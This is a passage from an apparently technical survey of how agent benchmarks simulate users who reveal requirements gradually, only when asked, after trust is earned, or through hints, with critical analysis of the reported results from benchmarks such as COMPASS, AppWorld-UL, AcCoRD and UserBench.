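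Splitting information over several turns may reduce programming agents' performance less. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) compares single and split prompts on 700 tasks with four models. Splitting roughly doubled the cost of running the agent, but success rates rose in some cases and fell in others, by about as much as they varied between repeated runs. A coding agent can reread its files and run tests after each new request, so a late requirement may add work without making the agent fail.

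### A chance of disclosure at every turn

*COMPASS* has 281 tasks in which agents search for hotels, flights and permits for trips to US national parks. The user's first message gives basics such as the destination, dates and budget. Many users hold back other requirements, such as a flight with wifi or a hotel within 90 minutes of the airport, and disclose them gradually.

A program controls when the simulated user reveals each requirement. At the start, it makes the user slow, medium or fast, with equal chances, and sets a disclosure probability of 0.4 to 0.6 for a slow user, 0.6 to 0.8 for a medium one and 0.8 to 1.0 for a fast one. At every turn, with that probability, it adds one requirement to the simulator's prompt with an instruction to mention it. Until then the requirement is missing from the prompt, so the simulator cannot reveal it, even in reply to a question.

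The average length of this process is easy to calculate. If the probability is *p*, each requirement takes 1/*p* turns on average, so *k* requirements take

k / p turns.

A simulated user who reveals one requirement per turn with probability 0.5 needs 10 turns on average to reveal five requirements. At a probability of 0.9, the average is about 5.6 turns. The New York traveller, who has three facts to add, would need 6 turns or about 3.3. In the COMPASS sample tasks, the user holds back between zero and three requirements, so slow and fast users usually differ by a few turns.

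That difference can decide the outcome if a benchmark limits the number of turns. The simulated user has disclosed all five requirements by turn *T* if at least five of the first *T* draws succeed. The table shows the probability of this at the midpoint of each speed range.

| User | Probability per turn | Average turns | Within 6 turns | Within 8 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 15 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
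| Slow | 0.5 | 10 | 11% | 36% | 62% | 94% |
| Medium | 0.7 | 7.1 | 42% | 81% | 95% | over 99% |
| Fast | 0.9 | 5.6 | 89% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With a limit of eight turns, even a perfect agent would lack some of the requirements in nearly two-thirds of its conversations with slow users. It could succeed in those only by luck, for instance by proposing a hotel that happened to meet an undisclosed requirement. Even a limit of ten turns, the average for a slow user, cuts off more than a third of these conversations. A designer who wants to measure how well agents handle late information could start counting turns once the user has disclosed everything, as COMPASS does when it measures how many extra turns an agent needs to reach its final recommendation.

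### What COMPASS shows about each setting

Speed is one of four settings that make up a COMPASS user, along with trust in the agent, attention to mistakes and conversational style. Three speeds, two levels of trust, two of attention and nine styles give 3 × 2 × 2 × 9 = 108 types of user.

Four-fifths of users are trusting, so the types are not equally common. If the nine styles are equally likely, 281 tasks give about four conversations for each type of trusting user and one for each type of questioning user. The axes also overlap, because a "trusting" user can have a suspicious style. In one of the nine styles, the customer fears a scam and questions everything, and in another, the customer demands a reason for every suggestion.

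COMPASS reports results for three of the axes but does not cleanly isolate any of them. For speed, it groups conversations by how many turns the user took to disclose everything, and agents did worse when disclosure took more turns. Some of the decline could come from harder tasks, because a user with three hidden requirements takes longer than a user with none, and most agents satisfy constraints less often as the number of constraints grows. The program assigns speeds at random, so comparing slow and fast users directly would have avoided this problem.

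The trust comparison measures how often the agent's plan ranks in the top 5% of all plans that meet the user's requirements. GPT-5's plans did so for 55.6% of trusting users and 52.4% of questioning ones, and none of the seven models tested showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups. However, with only about 56 questioning users per model, a difference would have to be roughly 15 points to be significant.

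COMPASS measures how much each model's success rate varies across the nine styles, relative to its average, and finds the least variation for GPT-5 (13%) and the most for Qwen3-8B (43%). Each style has only about 31 tasks, so chance alone would produce a variation of about 16% for a model with GPT-5's success rate and 43% for one with Qwen3-8B's. The figures are therefore not evidence that either model reacts to a customer's tone. COMPASS does not report a separate result for attention to mistakes.

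### Why late information is harder to use

A user who gives information over several turns could lower an agent's performance in at least three ways. The agent may commit itself before it has the facts, fail to combine facts from different messages, or handle a longer conversation badly.

The transcripts that Laban and colleagues collected contain signs that models commit to an answer early. In code and maths conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Correct Python programs were also 27% longer when the instruction came in pieces, which suggests that models patched their old answers instead of starting again. Models also seem to have trouble using facts scattered across turns. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations pointed to documents from that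 turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns. These are correlations, and problems that lead models to guess early may also be harder for other reasons.

Experiments separate the causes better, provided they use the right baseline. In *SCB* (2026), a test of speech models, GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% with the original question, 81.6% with the pieces together in one turn and 76.6% with the pieces spread over several turns. To isolate timing, the right baseline is the same pieces in one turn, and spreading them over several turns lowered the score by five points. If the original question were the baseline, spreading the information would seem to help.

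Giving information over more turns can also help. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tests models that look up documents before answering. Some of them did worse when the question was split into a list of pieces, but recovered part of the loss when the pieces came one at a time, because each turn prompted another search. Each system still scored lower than it did on the original question. An agent that searches for flights might benefit in the same way when a customer gives details gradually.

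Laban and colleagues tested whether models could recover by adding a final message that repeated every piece of information and told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. This raised GPT-4o's average across four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model averaged 90.9 when given the same list in a fresh conversation. The final message contained all the facts, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the conversation before it, either its length or what the model had written.

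Li and colleagues tested whether the model's earlier replies lowered its scores because of their content or their length. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again. In a second version, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. On the 264 conversations tested in both versions, scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and 0.068 with the long ones. The harm therefore came from the content of the earlier replies, not their length.

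However, removing the model's replies closed only about a seventh of the gap between full instructions and pieces, raising the average score over all 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose by 0.223 on tool calls but fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because the model lost useful work along with its mistakes. Since most of the gap remained, models probably also have trouble combining facts from separate messages. The test is imperfect because the user's messages were replies to the original answers and may make less sense after "Acknowledged".

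Training can remove much of the difficulty, at least on maths. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small models first to wait or ask when information was missing, and then to answer a conversation in pieces as they would answer the bulleted list. This closed 75% to 100% of the gap, so the models already had the ability but were not using it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running memory of the conversation, which also reduced the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and also rejects lack of ability as the cause. Its remedy is a second model that turns the user's scattered messages into explicit instructions.

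For agents that take actions, swapping the earlier replies is not a sufficient control. If an agent books a flight before it hears about the bag, editing the transcript does not undo the booking in the database. A fair comparison has to run the whole task again from the same starting state. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) does this for programming. One agent receives the full specification at the start and another receives it in stages, but both begin with the same files and must meet the same final requirements. A travel version could add a third condition, in which the user still gives the facts in stages but the agent cannot book until it has all of them. If agents scored as well in that condition as with upfront disclosure, premature bookings would account for the lower scores under staged disclosure.

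## Information given only in response to the agent

Under gradual disclosure, the New York traveller mentions the bag in the fourth message whatever the agent does. If disclosure is reactive instead, an agent that asks good questions may hear about the bag as early as the second message, while one that books without asking may never hear about it.

A reactive simulated user works by a rule that connects the agent's behaviour to what the user releases. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark for agents in finance, gives such a rule in symbols. If H is the set of facts hidden from the agent and a_t is the agent's message at turn t, the user releases

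Q(a_t) ⊆ H,

the hidden facts that the message asks about or makes a proposal on. A fixed schedule would depend only on t.

### Rules from loose to strict

Under the loosest rule, the user answers any reasonable question and may volunteer more information. One simulator prompt in *InfoPO* (2026), a method for training agents, instructs the user to give complete answers, to ask for a more specific question if the agent is too vague, and to volunteer more when the agent is making good progress.

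A stricter user answers only specific questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulator releases a fact only if the agent's question matches it. Any other question gets a stock reply such as "you decide for me", which gives no clue to what remains hidden. If the agent asks about "any requirements for your meal", the user names only the occasion. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, a user wants to repay a friend for a ticket. The user gives the friend's name when asked which friend, and the amount, $85, only when asked how much.

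An even stricter rule can have the simulated user reveal a preference only after the agent shows an option that brings it to mind. The strictest rule makes the user withhold information until the agent has earned some trust, so even a perfectly worded question may not elicit it.

How strict a disclosure rule should be depends partly on the task. The simulated user in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) has the answer to a maths problem but may never reveal it. It can only judge the agent's attempt or point to a wrong step. For programming tasks, the same simulator answers whatever the agent asks but does not paste the whole specification.

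### Clarification, confirmation and impossible requests

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the specific-question rule to agents that operate nine simulated apps, including a shop, an email service and a payment service. It starts from tasks that an agent could finish alone and introduces a gap that only the user can fill.

The gap takes three forms. In one clarification task, the user asks the agent to attach a workout note to an email, but there are two such notes. In one infeasible task, the user wants an email forwarded to an address that doesn't exist, and supplies the right address once the agent reports the problem. In one confirmation task, the user's brother has sent money for an order, and the user has told the agent to check back if the sum doesn't match the price. There are 102 tasks of each form, and another 210 that combine two or three forms.

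The researchers made each gap themselves, so they know which questions the agent needs to ask. They give the simulator these questions and their answers. Before replying, the simulator must identify which of the questions the agent's message matches. If none match, it tells the agent to decide for itself or ask something else.

To succeed, an agent must leave the apps in the right state and ask every necessary question, so a lucky guess about the workout note doesn't count. When the simulated user refused to answer anything, an agent built on GPT-5.5 still left the apps in the right state by guessing in 24.5% of the clarification tasks.

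The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 48.6% of all tasks. Its success rate was about 61% for infeasible and confirmation tasks, 50% for clarification tasks and 35.7% for combinations. The GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 41.8% of tasks overall, but in 78.1% when it had all the user's answers from the start. Success in the 41.8% condition also required the agent to have asked its questions, so scoring may explain a little of the gap. Most of the gap comes from the agent having to notice that information is missing and ask for it.

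Programming agents show a similar gap. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 75% to 89% when agents had full information, and 4% to 24% when they had to judge when to ask.

The two benchmarks treat unnecessary questions differently. Chen and colleagues do not penalise them, because their list may omit a reasonable question. An agent could therefore ask the user many unnecessary questions without losing points, though the agents that asked more did not reliably score higher. Elfeki and colleagues use a measure called Ask-F1, which falls when an agent misses a necessary question or asks an unnecessary one.

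### A price for each answer

Another way to discourage needless questions is to penalize them. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) assigns every piece of information a penalty that reflects its sensitivity. In its airline tasks, the penalty is 1 for basic facts about the customer, 2 for the customer's goals and constraints, 4 for identifiers such as a reservation number, and 5 for the conditions for success. A refusal or an "I don't know" carries a penalty of 3, so a question that the user cannot answer is penalized more than one about the user's goals.

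The simulated user must reveal the least sensitive information that answers the question, and then label the reply with its cost. If c_t is the cost at turn t, the agent's problem is to maximise success while keeping

c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T ≤ C_max.

The travel tasks have only three penalty levels, with preferences at 2 and refusals at 3. An agent that asks the New York traveller about price, hours and luggage in three separate messages gets a total penalty of 6, and two unanswerable questions would raise it to 12. Asking about all three in one message brings a penalty of only 2, because each reply is scored by its most sensitive fact. However, some simulated users would refuse such a message. Ma and colleagues give each user one of four personas, one of which accepts only a single question at a time. Another answers only multiple-choice questions, so what the agent learns from that user depends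 on the form of the question.

Communication Policy Evolution is a method for improving the agent's instructions on when to ask in plain text and when to show the user a form. A language model reads past conversations and rewrites the instructions, and the method keeps a rewrite if the agent then completes tasks better. Costs don't affect this choice, despite the formula above. The rewritten instructions gave the best or joint best task score in all nine combinations of agent, simulator and benchmark. A separate score for low cost and few questions rose in six combinations and fell in two.

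Ma and colleagues also gave software-repair agents the full specification at the start. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 0.135 to 0.387, which they take as evidence that missing information is the main obstacle. However, their full specification includes the file and function to change, and users who report bugs rarely know either. They acknowledge that a fixed scale of sensitivity simplifies real disclosure, which depends on the situation.

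### Preferences that form during the conversation

All these rules assume that users know what they want before the agent asks. *AcCoRD* drops this assumption for some preferences. It has 100 shopping scenarios, set in a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products, and 100 travel scenarios adapted from *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Each scenario mixes four kinds of preference, each with its own release rule.

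A hard underspecified preference is a firm requirement that the user leaves out of the opening message, such as a shoe size. The user reveals it when the agent asks directly. A soft preference is flexible: a traveller may want a king-size room but be 70% satisfied without one. The user reveals this flexibility only after the agent reports difficulty, and never gives the percentage.

An unachievable preference is one that no available option meets. For example, a simulated traveller wants a business-class upgrade for under $150 but would accept $200 as a fallback. The traveller mentions the $200 only after the agent has said that no upgrade costs less than $150. The agent earns full marks if it meets the fallback.

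A triggered preference doesn't exist until the agent presents the relevant information. In the benchmark's example, a traveller to New York realises they need checked luggage when they see a fare that includes it. If the agent only asks whether the traveller has any other requirements, the simulator deflects, because the traveller doesn't have an answer yet. A question triggers the preference only if it names the feature, which has the same effect as showing the option. Naming the right feature is hard in a large shop, where the triggered preferences are for unusual product details that few people would think of beforehand.

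A second call to a language model checks every reply against the simulator's instructions and the conversation so far before the agent sees it. If the check finds an error, such as a wish revealed too early, the simulator tries again, up to five times.

The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how fully agents satisfied each kind of preference in the conversations they completed. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

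| Domain | Agent | Hard | Soft | Unachievable | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Travel | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
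| | GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Soft preferences have the highest scores partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to meet them. Triggered preferences are clearly the hardest kind only in shopping, although *AcCoRD* describes them as the hardest in both domains. In travel, only Llama did clearly worse on triggered preferences than on unachievable ones. The travel tasks offer about 14 options per booking, one of which meets every preference, so an agent that meets the other preferences will often meet the triggered one by accident.

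The low shopping scores are harder to interpret for two reasons. The 100 scenarios contain only about 35 triggered preferences, too few to separate agents that differ by a few points. Also, when an agent presented the right feature, the simulator revealed the preference in only 78% of shopping cases and 75% of travel cases, so some agents did what the rule required and still didn't learn the preference. But these withheld preferences can't account for scores below 0.25, because the agents rarely consulted the shopper at all, and DeepSeek typically bought something without sending a message.

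One attempt to correct this used a prompt that made the agent declare, before each step, whether it was uncertain about any preference that mattered. The agent had to write to the user if it was uncertain and act if it wasn't. Weaker models then asked too much and ran out of turns. Llama completed 96% of the travel tasks without this prompt and 23% with it. Stronger models gained little or nothing. Claude wrote 7.5 messages per travel task instead of 4.5, but its score for triggered preferences rose only from 0.651 to 0.657. An agent can report uncertainty about a preference it suspects, such as a price limit. The prompt gives it little help in deciding which options to show, because it has no reason to be uncertain about a wish that the user hasn't formed yet.

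### One flight under two rules

Suppose the New York traveller states the $300 limit at the start but withholds the dislike of night flights and the need for a checked bag. The airline has three flights: one at 11 p.m. for $240, one at 9 a.m. for $260 without a checked bag, and one at 10 a.m. for $285 with a checked bag. Only the 10 a.m. flight meets all three conditions.

One agent works through a checklist, asking which hours to avoid and whether the traveller has luggage, and then books. The other lists the three flights with their times and baggage terms and asks only which one the traveller would like. If the traveller has no preference, it books the cheapest.

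Under the specific-question rule, the checklist agent learns both facts and books the $285 flight. The second agent's question matches neither fact, so the traveller answers "you decide", and the agent books the night flight.

Now suppose the traveller forms both wishes only when shown a relevant option. The checklist agent is told "I haven't thought about it" twice and books the cheapest flight, which is at 11 p.m. When the second agent lists the options, the traveller rules out the night flight and asks for the fare with the bag. This reverses the two agents' results, although neither changed its behaviour. Under the rule in *FINCOSMOS*, where both questions and proposals release information, both agents would probably succeed.

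### Disclosure that the agent has to earn

People also withhold information they have when they don't yet trust the listener. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionBench*, included this behaviour in a test of AI companions, which people talk to for company or emotional support. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, then described the mechanism in enough detail for others to rebuild it.

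Each simulated user has a list of things they might say, at three depths: surface facts, feelings, and deep vulnerabilities. Five gates, numbered 0 to 4, control which of these the user can reveal. The user starts at gate 0, the opening. Gate 1 covers things the user reveals when the agent asks or the topic arises. Gate 2 represents feeling heard, gate 3 feeling safe, and gate 4 deep trust. Gates 0 and 1 allow only surface facts, gates 2 and 3 allow feelings, and gate 4 allows the deepest material. Each agent reply falls into one of eight classes, and the class determines the next gate.

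| The agent's reply | Effect on the gate |
|---|---|
| Accurately names what the user feels | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
| Stays attentive for another turn without judging | Rises to 3, but only from 2 |
| Stays steady after a painful disclosure | Rises to 4, but only from 3 |
| Keeps up the existing warmth | No change |
| Rushes into advice | No change |
| Is bland, such as a platitude or a practical question | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
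| Touches one of the user's sore points | Falls by 1 |
| Judges or lectures | Falls by 1 |

One persona is a woman whose parents keep pressing her to meet possible husbands. She complains about this in her first message. If the agent recognises how tiring the pressure is, she may admit she does want a partner. If it stays attentive, she may add she isn't over her last relationship. At gate 4 she could say she fears nobody will ever want her, but the rules allow her never to reveal this.

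If the agent instead argues that her parents mean well, she turns her wish for company into a joke. One lecture also sends a user who felt safe back to gate 2, and the agent then needs two good replies, in the right order, to reach gate 4.

This design distinguishes between asking many questions and making the user willing to speak. Under the rule in AppWorld-UL, an agent that asks enough questions will eventually learn everything. In this design, practical questions count as bland, so twenty of them leave the user at the surface, and one asked at the wrong moment closes open gates. A bland reply at gate 4 sends the user back to gate 1, whereas a lecture sends the user back only to gate 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no theory supports this detail. They included it so that an agent could not keep a user's deep trust through a long run of empty replies.

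Warmth alone doesn't open the gates either. In an example from CompanionBench, a user is terrified of getting married. One agent observes that marriage looks to her like giving up her own say, and she opens up. Another calls her "sweetheart" and assures her that the couple will be happy, and she withdraws. Across the 28 agents in CompanionBench, the depth of disclosure an agent earned correlated only weakly with its overall quality rating (0.25), while the share of its replies that opened a gate correlated at 0.94. However, the same language model helped produce both the ratings and the reply labels, which may have raised the second figure.

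### Whether the gate changes the rankings

A program applied the table of gates when the researchers generated training conversations, but during a test the trained simulator has to follow the rules by itself. To check that it does, Liu and colleagues ran each persona with a supportive agent and with a hurtful one. They scored a persona +1 if it got past surface facts only with the supportive agent, −1 if it did so only with the hurtful one, and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.68 for the trained simulator in English and 0.14 for an untrained model, whose simulated users opened up to almost any agent.

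The researchers then removed the information about which gate each item belonged to from the simulator's training examples. They compared the rankings of 12 companion agents before and after this change, with each agent talking to 100 personas. Some agents moved by up to three places, although no agent's own score changed detectably. Rerunning an unchanged simulator with a new random seed moved agents by at most one place.

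Liu and colleagues conclude that the evaluation depends on the gate, but their evidence is weaker than the comparison of three places with one suggests. Removing the information required training a new simulator, whereas the rerun involved no new training, so the rerun doesn't show how much two training runs would differ even with the same information. For the larger of their two simulators, removing the information also made no detectable difference to how selectively users opened up, so it is unclear why the rankings moved. The choice of model mattered more. With all its gate information, the smaller simulator ranked agents up to five places away from their original positions, while the larger one almost reproduced the original ranking, with a correlation of 0.993.

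By contrast, using a prompted GPT-5.1 as the simulator kept the ranking nearly intact, with a correlation of 0.972, but raised every agent's score by about half a point. Comparing only the rankings would not have revealed this increase.

The researchers also examined 999 real conversations with an AI companion. People tended to share deeper things after the agent had done what the gates require. But once separate calls to the judging model labelled the two sides of the conversation, the number of gate-opening replies did not reliably predict how deep a person eventually went. The deepest level is also hard to identify. When five people sorted items into the three depths, their majority choice matched the original label for only 35% of the deepest items, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

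### Are agents only guessing the rule?

One objection to a strict rule is that it tests whether the agent can guess the rule. A human travel agent might reasonably ask, "Is there anything else I should know?" A simulated user who answers only specific questions may reply that they have no particular preference, even though the specification contains two preferences. If the agent believes this reply and books a flight, it fails because it trusted the customer's answer.

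Under looser rules, a simulator may tell the agent everything in response to a vague question, which gives the agent no reason to ask better ones. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, when they trained a small model to ask questions on an agent's behalf. They rewarded each question according to how much the answer raised the model's estimate of the user's true goal. With a very helpful simulated user, even a generic question could earn the reward, so they trained the model with a simulated user that gave task details only in response to specific, relevant questions.

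Deng and colleagues also tested the questioner in τ-bench, whose simulated user is more forthcoming than the strict one. The agent's average success rate was 15.4% without the questioner, 14.9% with an untrained version and 17.8% with the trained one. The trained version also asked fewer questions, 1.3 per task instead of 4.2. This suggests that some of what it learned applies beyond the strict user's rule, although the gain is small and both users were language models.

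A more direct test would be to tell agents the rule in advance. If scores rose sharply once an agent knew that the user answered only specific questions, the earlier failures would reflect the rule more than the agent's ability to find out what a customer wants. But agents could then exploit the rule. With triggered preferences, an agent could list every condition of every fare in a single message and get the user to reveal every hidden preference. A real traveller would probably stop reading, but the scoring in *AcCoRD* would not penalise the agent for the message's length.

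## Preferences stated outright or hinted at

A disclosure rule determines when the New York traveller mentions night flights, but not how clearly. The traveller can state the preference plainly or leave it implicit. Benchmark designers use "implicit" for at least three kinds of unclear preference: a hint, a reaction to something the agent has done, and a preference the user has not yet settled.

| Case | The traveller's line | What the agent has to do |
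|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | "No night flights, please." | Follow the instruction |
| Hinted at | "I never manage to sleep on planes." | Work out what the remark means for the booking |
| Shown in a reaction | "Eleven at night? I have a meeting the next morning." | Work out what is wrong with the offer and what would be better |
| Not yet settled | "I don't know. Does it matter when I fly?" | Show some flights or explain the difference |

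In the first three cases, the traveller already wants to avoid night flights, so the agent can in principle find that out. In the last case, the traveller does not have this preference yet, as with the triggered preferences in *AcCoRD*.

A traveller's reaction to a particular flight gives the agent definite information, but only after the agent has made an offer. It also doesn't show where the traveller's limit is, since someone who rejects 11 p.m. may or may not accept 8 p.m.

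### Hints about the trip

UserBench, the July 2025 benchmark whose travel tasks *AcCoRD* later adapted, relies on hints throughout. Qian and colleagues collected 82 preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, and 902 indirect ways of expressing them, about 11 for each preference. A user who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule and a wish to "minimize transit time". The researchers checked that each hint implied the preference unambiguously without stating it outright. They don't report how often a reader who didn't already know the preference could infer it from the hint.

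The agent may never see the checked wording of the hint, because GPT-4o, which plays the user, is prompted to use the hint as inspiration and adapt it to the conversation. The new wording could be vaguer than the original or reveal the preference.

GPT-4o also decides when to release a hint by sorting each of the agent's messages into one of four types: a specific question about a preference the user has, a specific question about one the user lacks, a vague question, and anything else. For example, "Do you have any preferences for the car?" is vague, while asking for the exact model is specific. Only a specific question about an existing preference prompts a hint, and if it touches on several preferences, the user hints at just one. After three turns in a row without such a question, the simulator gives an unprompted hint about a randomly chosen preference.

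If the agent asks about a preference the simulated user lacks, the user replies that they either have no such preference yet or may already have mentioned it. This suggests that the simulator drops a preference from its list after hinting at it. An agent that asks what a hint meant may therefore learn nothing more, whereas a real traveller could explain.

For each booking, the agent's search returns a mix of three options that meet every preference, ten that break at least one, and five that are irrelevant or absurd, such as a flight lasting 1,000 hours. The cheapest correct option earns 1 point, the other two earn 0.8, and the rest earn nothing. A trip's score is the average over its bookings. The table shows results for five of the 11 models tested, both when agents could give only one answer per booking and when they could give several. "Preferences drawn out" is the share of preferences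 for which the agent got a hint by asking.

| Agent | Score, one answer | Preferences drawn out | Score, several answers | Preferences drawn out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 24.1% | 0.710 | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 23.9% | 0.673 | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.307 | 26.3% | 0.612 | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.210 | 18.9% | 0.391 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.206 | 13.0% | 0.411 | 10.8% |

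Qian and colleagues report that the models' answers matched all the user's intents only 20% of the time on average. This figure probably refers to individual bookings, not whole trips, because the 11 models' single answers met every preference for an average of 22% of bookings.

Some of these successes may be luck. An agent that discarded the five irrelevant options and picked one of the other 13 at random would score 0.20, and four of the 11 models scored between 0.198 and 0.210. Those four also lost points through failed searches, so they may have done better than chance on the options they saw. Scores from the setting that allows several answers are an even weaker measure of understanding, because wrong answers are not penalized. GPT-4o's score more than doubled in that setting, although it drew out fewer preferences.

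The paper also reports that when agents could give only one answer, even the best models drew out fewer than 30% of preferences by asking. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly exceeded 30% when it could give several answers. A preference counts as drawn out once the simulator hints at it, whether or not the agent understands the hint, so the low figures show that agents asked too few specific questions, not that they misread the hints. Claude Sonnet 4 drew out the most preferences but came third on score, perhaps because it misread some hints or failed to use what it had understood.

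### Newer scores on the same tasks

The UserBench results date from 2025, and later scores are hard to compare with them. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reused the test scenarios and scoring with a new interface for the agent, and reports that models did substantially worse than before. GPT-4o scored 0.364, which is substantially lower than its original score for several answers but slightly higher than its original score for one answer.

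In *InfoPO*, from 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.574 on the travel tasks and GPT-4.1 scored 0.554, but the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 0.596, compared with only 0.098 in *UserRL*. One difference is that GPT-4o played the user in *UserRL*, while GPT-4o-mini played the user in *InfoPO*. The smaller simulator may have hinted more openly, or GPT-4o-mini may find its own hints easier to understand. Either way, the higher scores in *InfoPO* are not good evidence that newer models understand hints better.

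Training on these tasks in *UserRL* raised the score of the small model Qwen3-4B from 0.141 to as much as 0.509. However, the training and test scenarios appear to combine preferences from the same pool of 82, so the model could have memorized which preferences particular remarks indicate. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) guards against this by reserving 8 of its 20 user preferences for testing. Those preferences concern how users like to interact with an agent, such as whether they welcome repeated questions.

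### Hints about how the agent should work

*PrefIx*, from February 2026, also tests preferences about how the agent works. For example, two travellers may want the same flight, but one wants to approve every step, while the other wants to hear from the agent only once it has made the booking. The benchmark defines 14 such attributes in four groups: how much of its work the agent shows, its pace, how much initiative it takes, and how it handles errors and uncertainty. Each attribute has two or three settings, 31 in total.

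Each simulated user receives one setting and can only hint at it. A user who likes a fast pace, for example, might put the whole task into one short message. This preference is hard to separate from disclosure, because the user hints at it by giving all the information upfront. An agent might work faster because it has the facts, without having recognised the preference.

How an agent interacts with a user is harder to score than whether it made the right booking, so *PrefIx* represents acts such as asking for confirmation or explaining a step as tool calls. A judge model compares the agent's calls with the sequence expected for the user's setting. Several judge models also rate the conversation from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of the user's experience, including the timing of the agent's initiatives, efficiency and mental effort.

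Adapting to the user's preference raised the average rating from 3.75 to 4.19 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 3.18 to 3.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gains were smaller for Claude Opus 4.5 (3.57 to 3.70) and Kimi K2 (3.67 to 3.80). The agents' behavior also matched the assigned preferences 18.5% better.

### Preferences that appear in reactions

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) studies preferences that depend on context and that users reveal through feedback. One simulated researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen, but welcomes computational methods when working with Dr. Park. Similarly, a traveller might refuse night flights before a meeting but choose them on holiday to save a night's hotel cost.

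To create the conversations, one language model played the user and another played an assistant. The user model scored each reply from 1 to 10 against the hidden preference, then gave feedback that hinted at it, for instance by pointing out a problem. The conversation continued until a reply scored 10.

In *CUPID*, the model under test reads eight of a user's past conversations, in which it took no part, and a new request from the same user. It has to infer which preference applies to the new request. Every model sees the same feedback, so *CUPID* is a cleaner test of interpretation than UserBench, where an agent that asks poor questions receives fewer hints.

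The benchmark has 756 such histories, divided equally into three types. In the simplest type, at least one earlier conversation has the same context and preference as the new request. The second type adds a conversation in which the user has the opposite preference in a different context. In the third, the user once held the opposite preference in the same context and has since changed it.

None of the ten models tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, exceeded 65% recall or 50% precision in inferring preferences. Recall measures how much of the true preference the model's answer covers, and precision measures how much of the answer belongs to the true preference. A model that correctly infers "no night flights before meetings" but wrongly adds "prefers window seats" loses precision. Models that inferred preferences better also tended to write replies that better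 satisfied those preferences, with a correlation of 0.764.

### Users who have not made up their minds

An agent cannot infer a preference that the user has not yet formed. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) simulates shoppers who begin with only a few preferences and form others during the conversation. A program keeps a list of the features on which the shopper has an opinion. The model that writes the shopper's messages receives only this list, so its messages cannot contain hints of preferences the shopper has not formed.

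How a feature gets added to the list depends on the feature and the shopper. For some features, such as price, the agent only needs to ask a question. For others, it has to show examples or explain something, such as how two fabrics differ. The New York traveller, for instance, might need an explanation to decide whether 45 minutes is long enough to change planes.

At the end, the shopper picks one of five items the agent recommends. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, shoppers picked the right item 57.0% of the time when questions could bring out every preference, but only 27.7% of the time when some preferences needed examples or explanations to bring them out. All five models tested asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. Some of the failures may come from the simulator, because the model that reads the agent's messages correctly identified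 the features in the agent's questions only 74% of the time.

Saracay and colleagues also asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Everyone requested examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. The requests are good evidence that people are often unsure what they want. The evidence that the examples and explanations resolved the uncertainty is weaker, because no comparison group heard the question again without either.

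*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between having a preference and not having one. Its simulated users can state an intention they have discovered but only allude to one that is still emerging. For example, a user who is beginning to want a pet in a poem might say "maybe a smaller animal?" This user cannot yet say what they mean, although the remark sounds like a hint from someone who already has a pet in mind.

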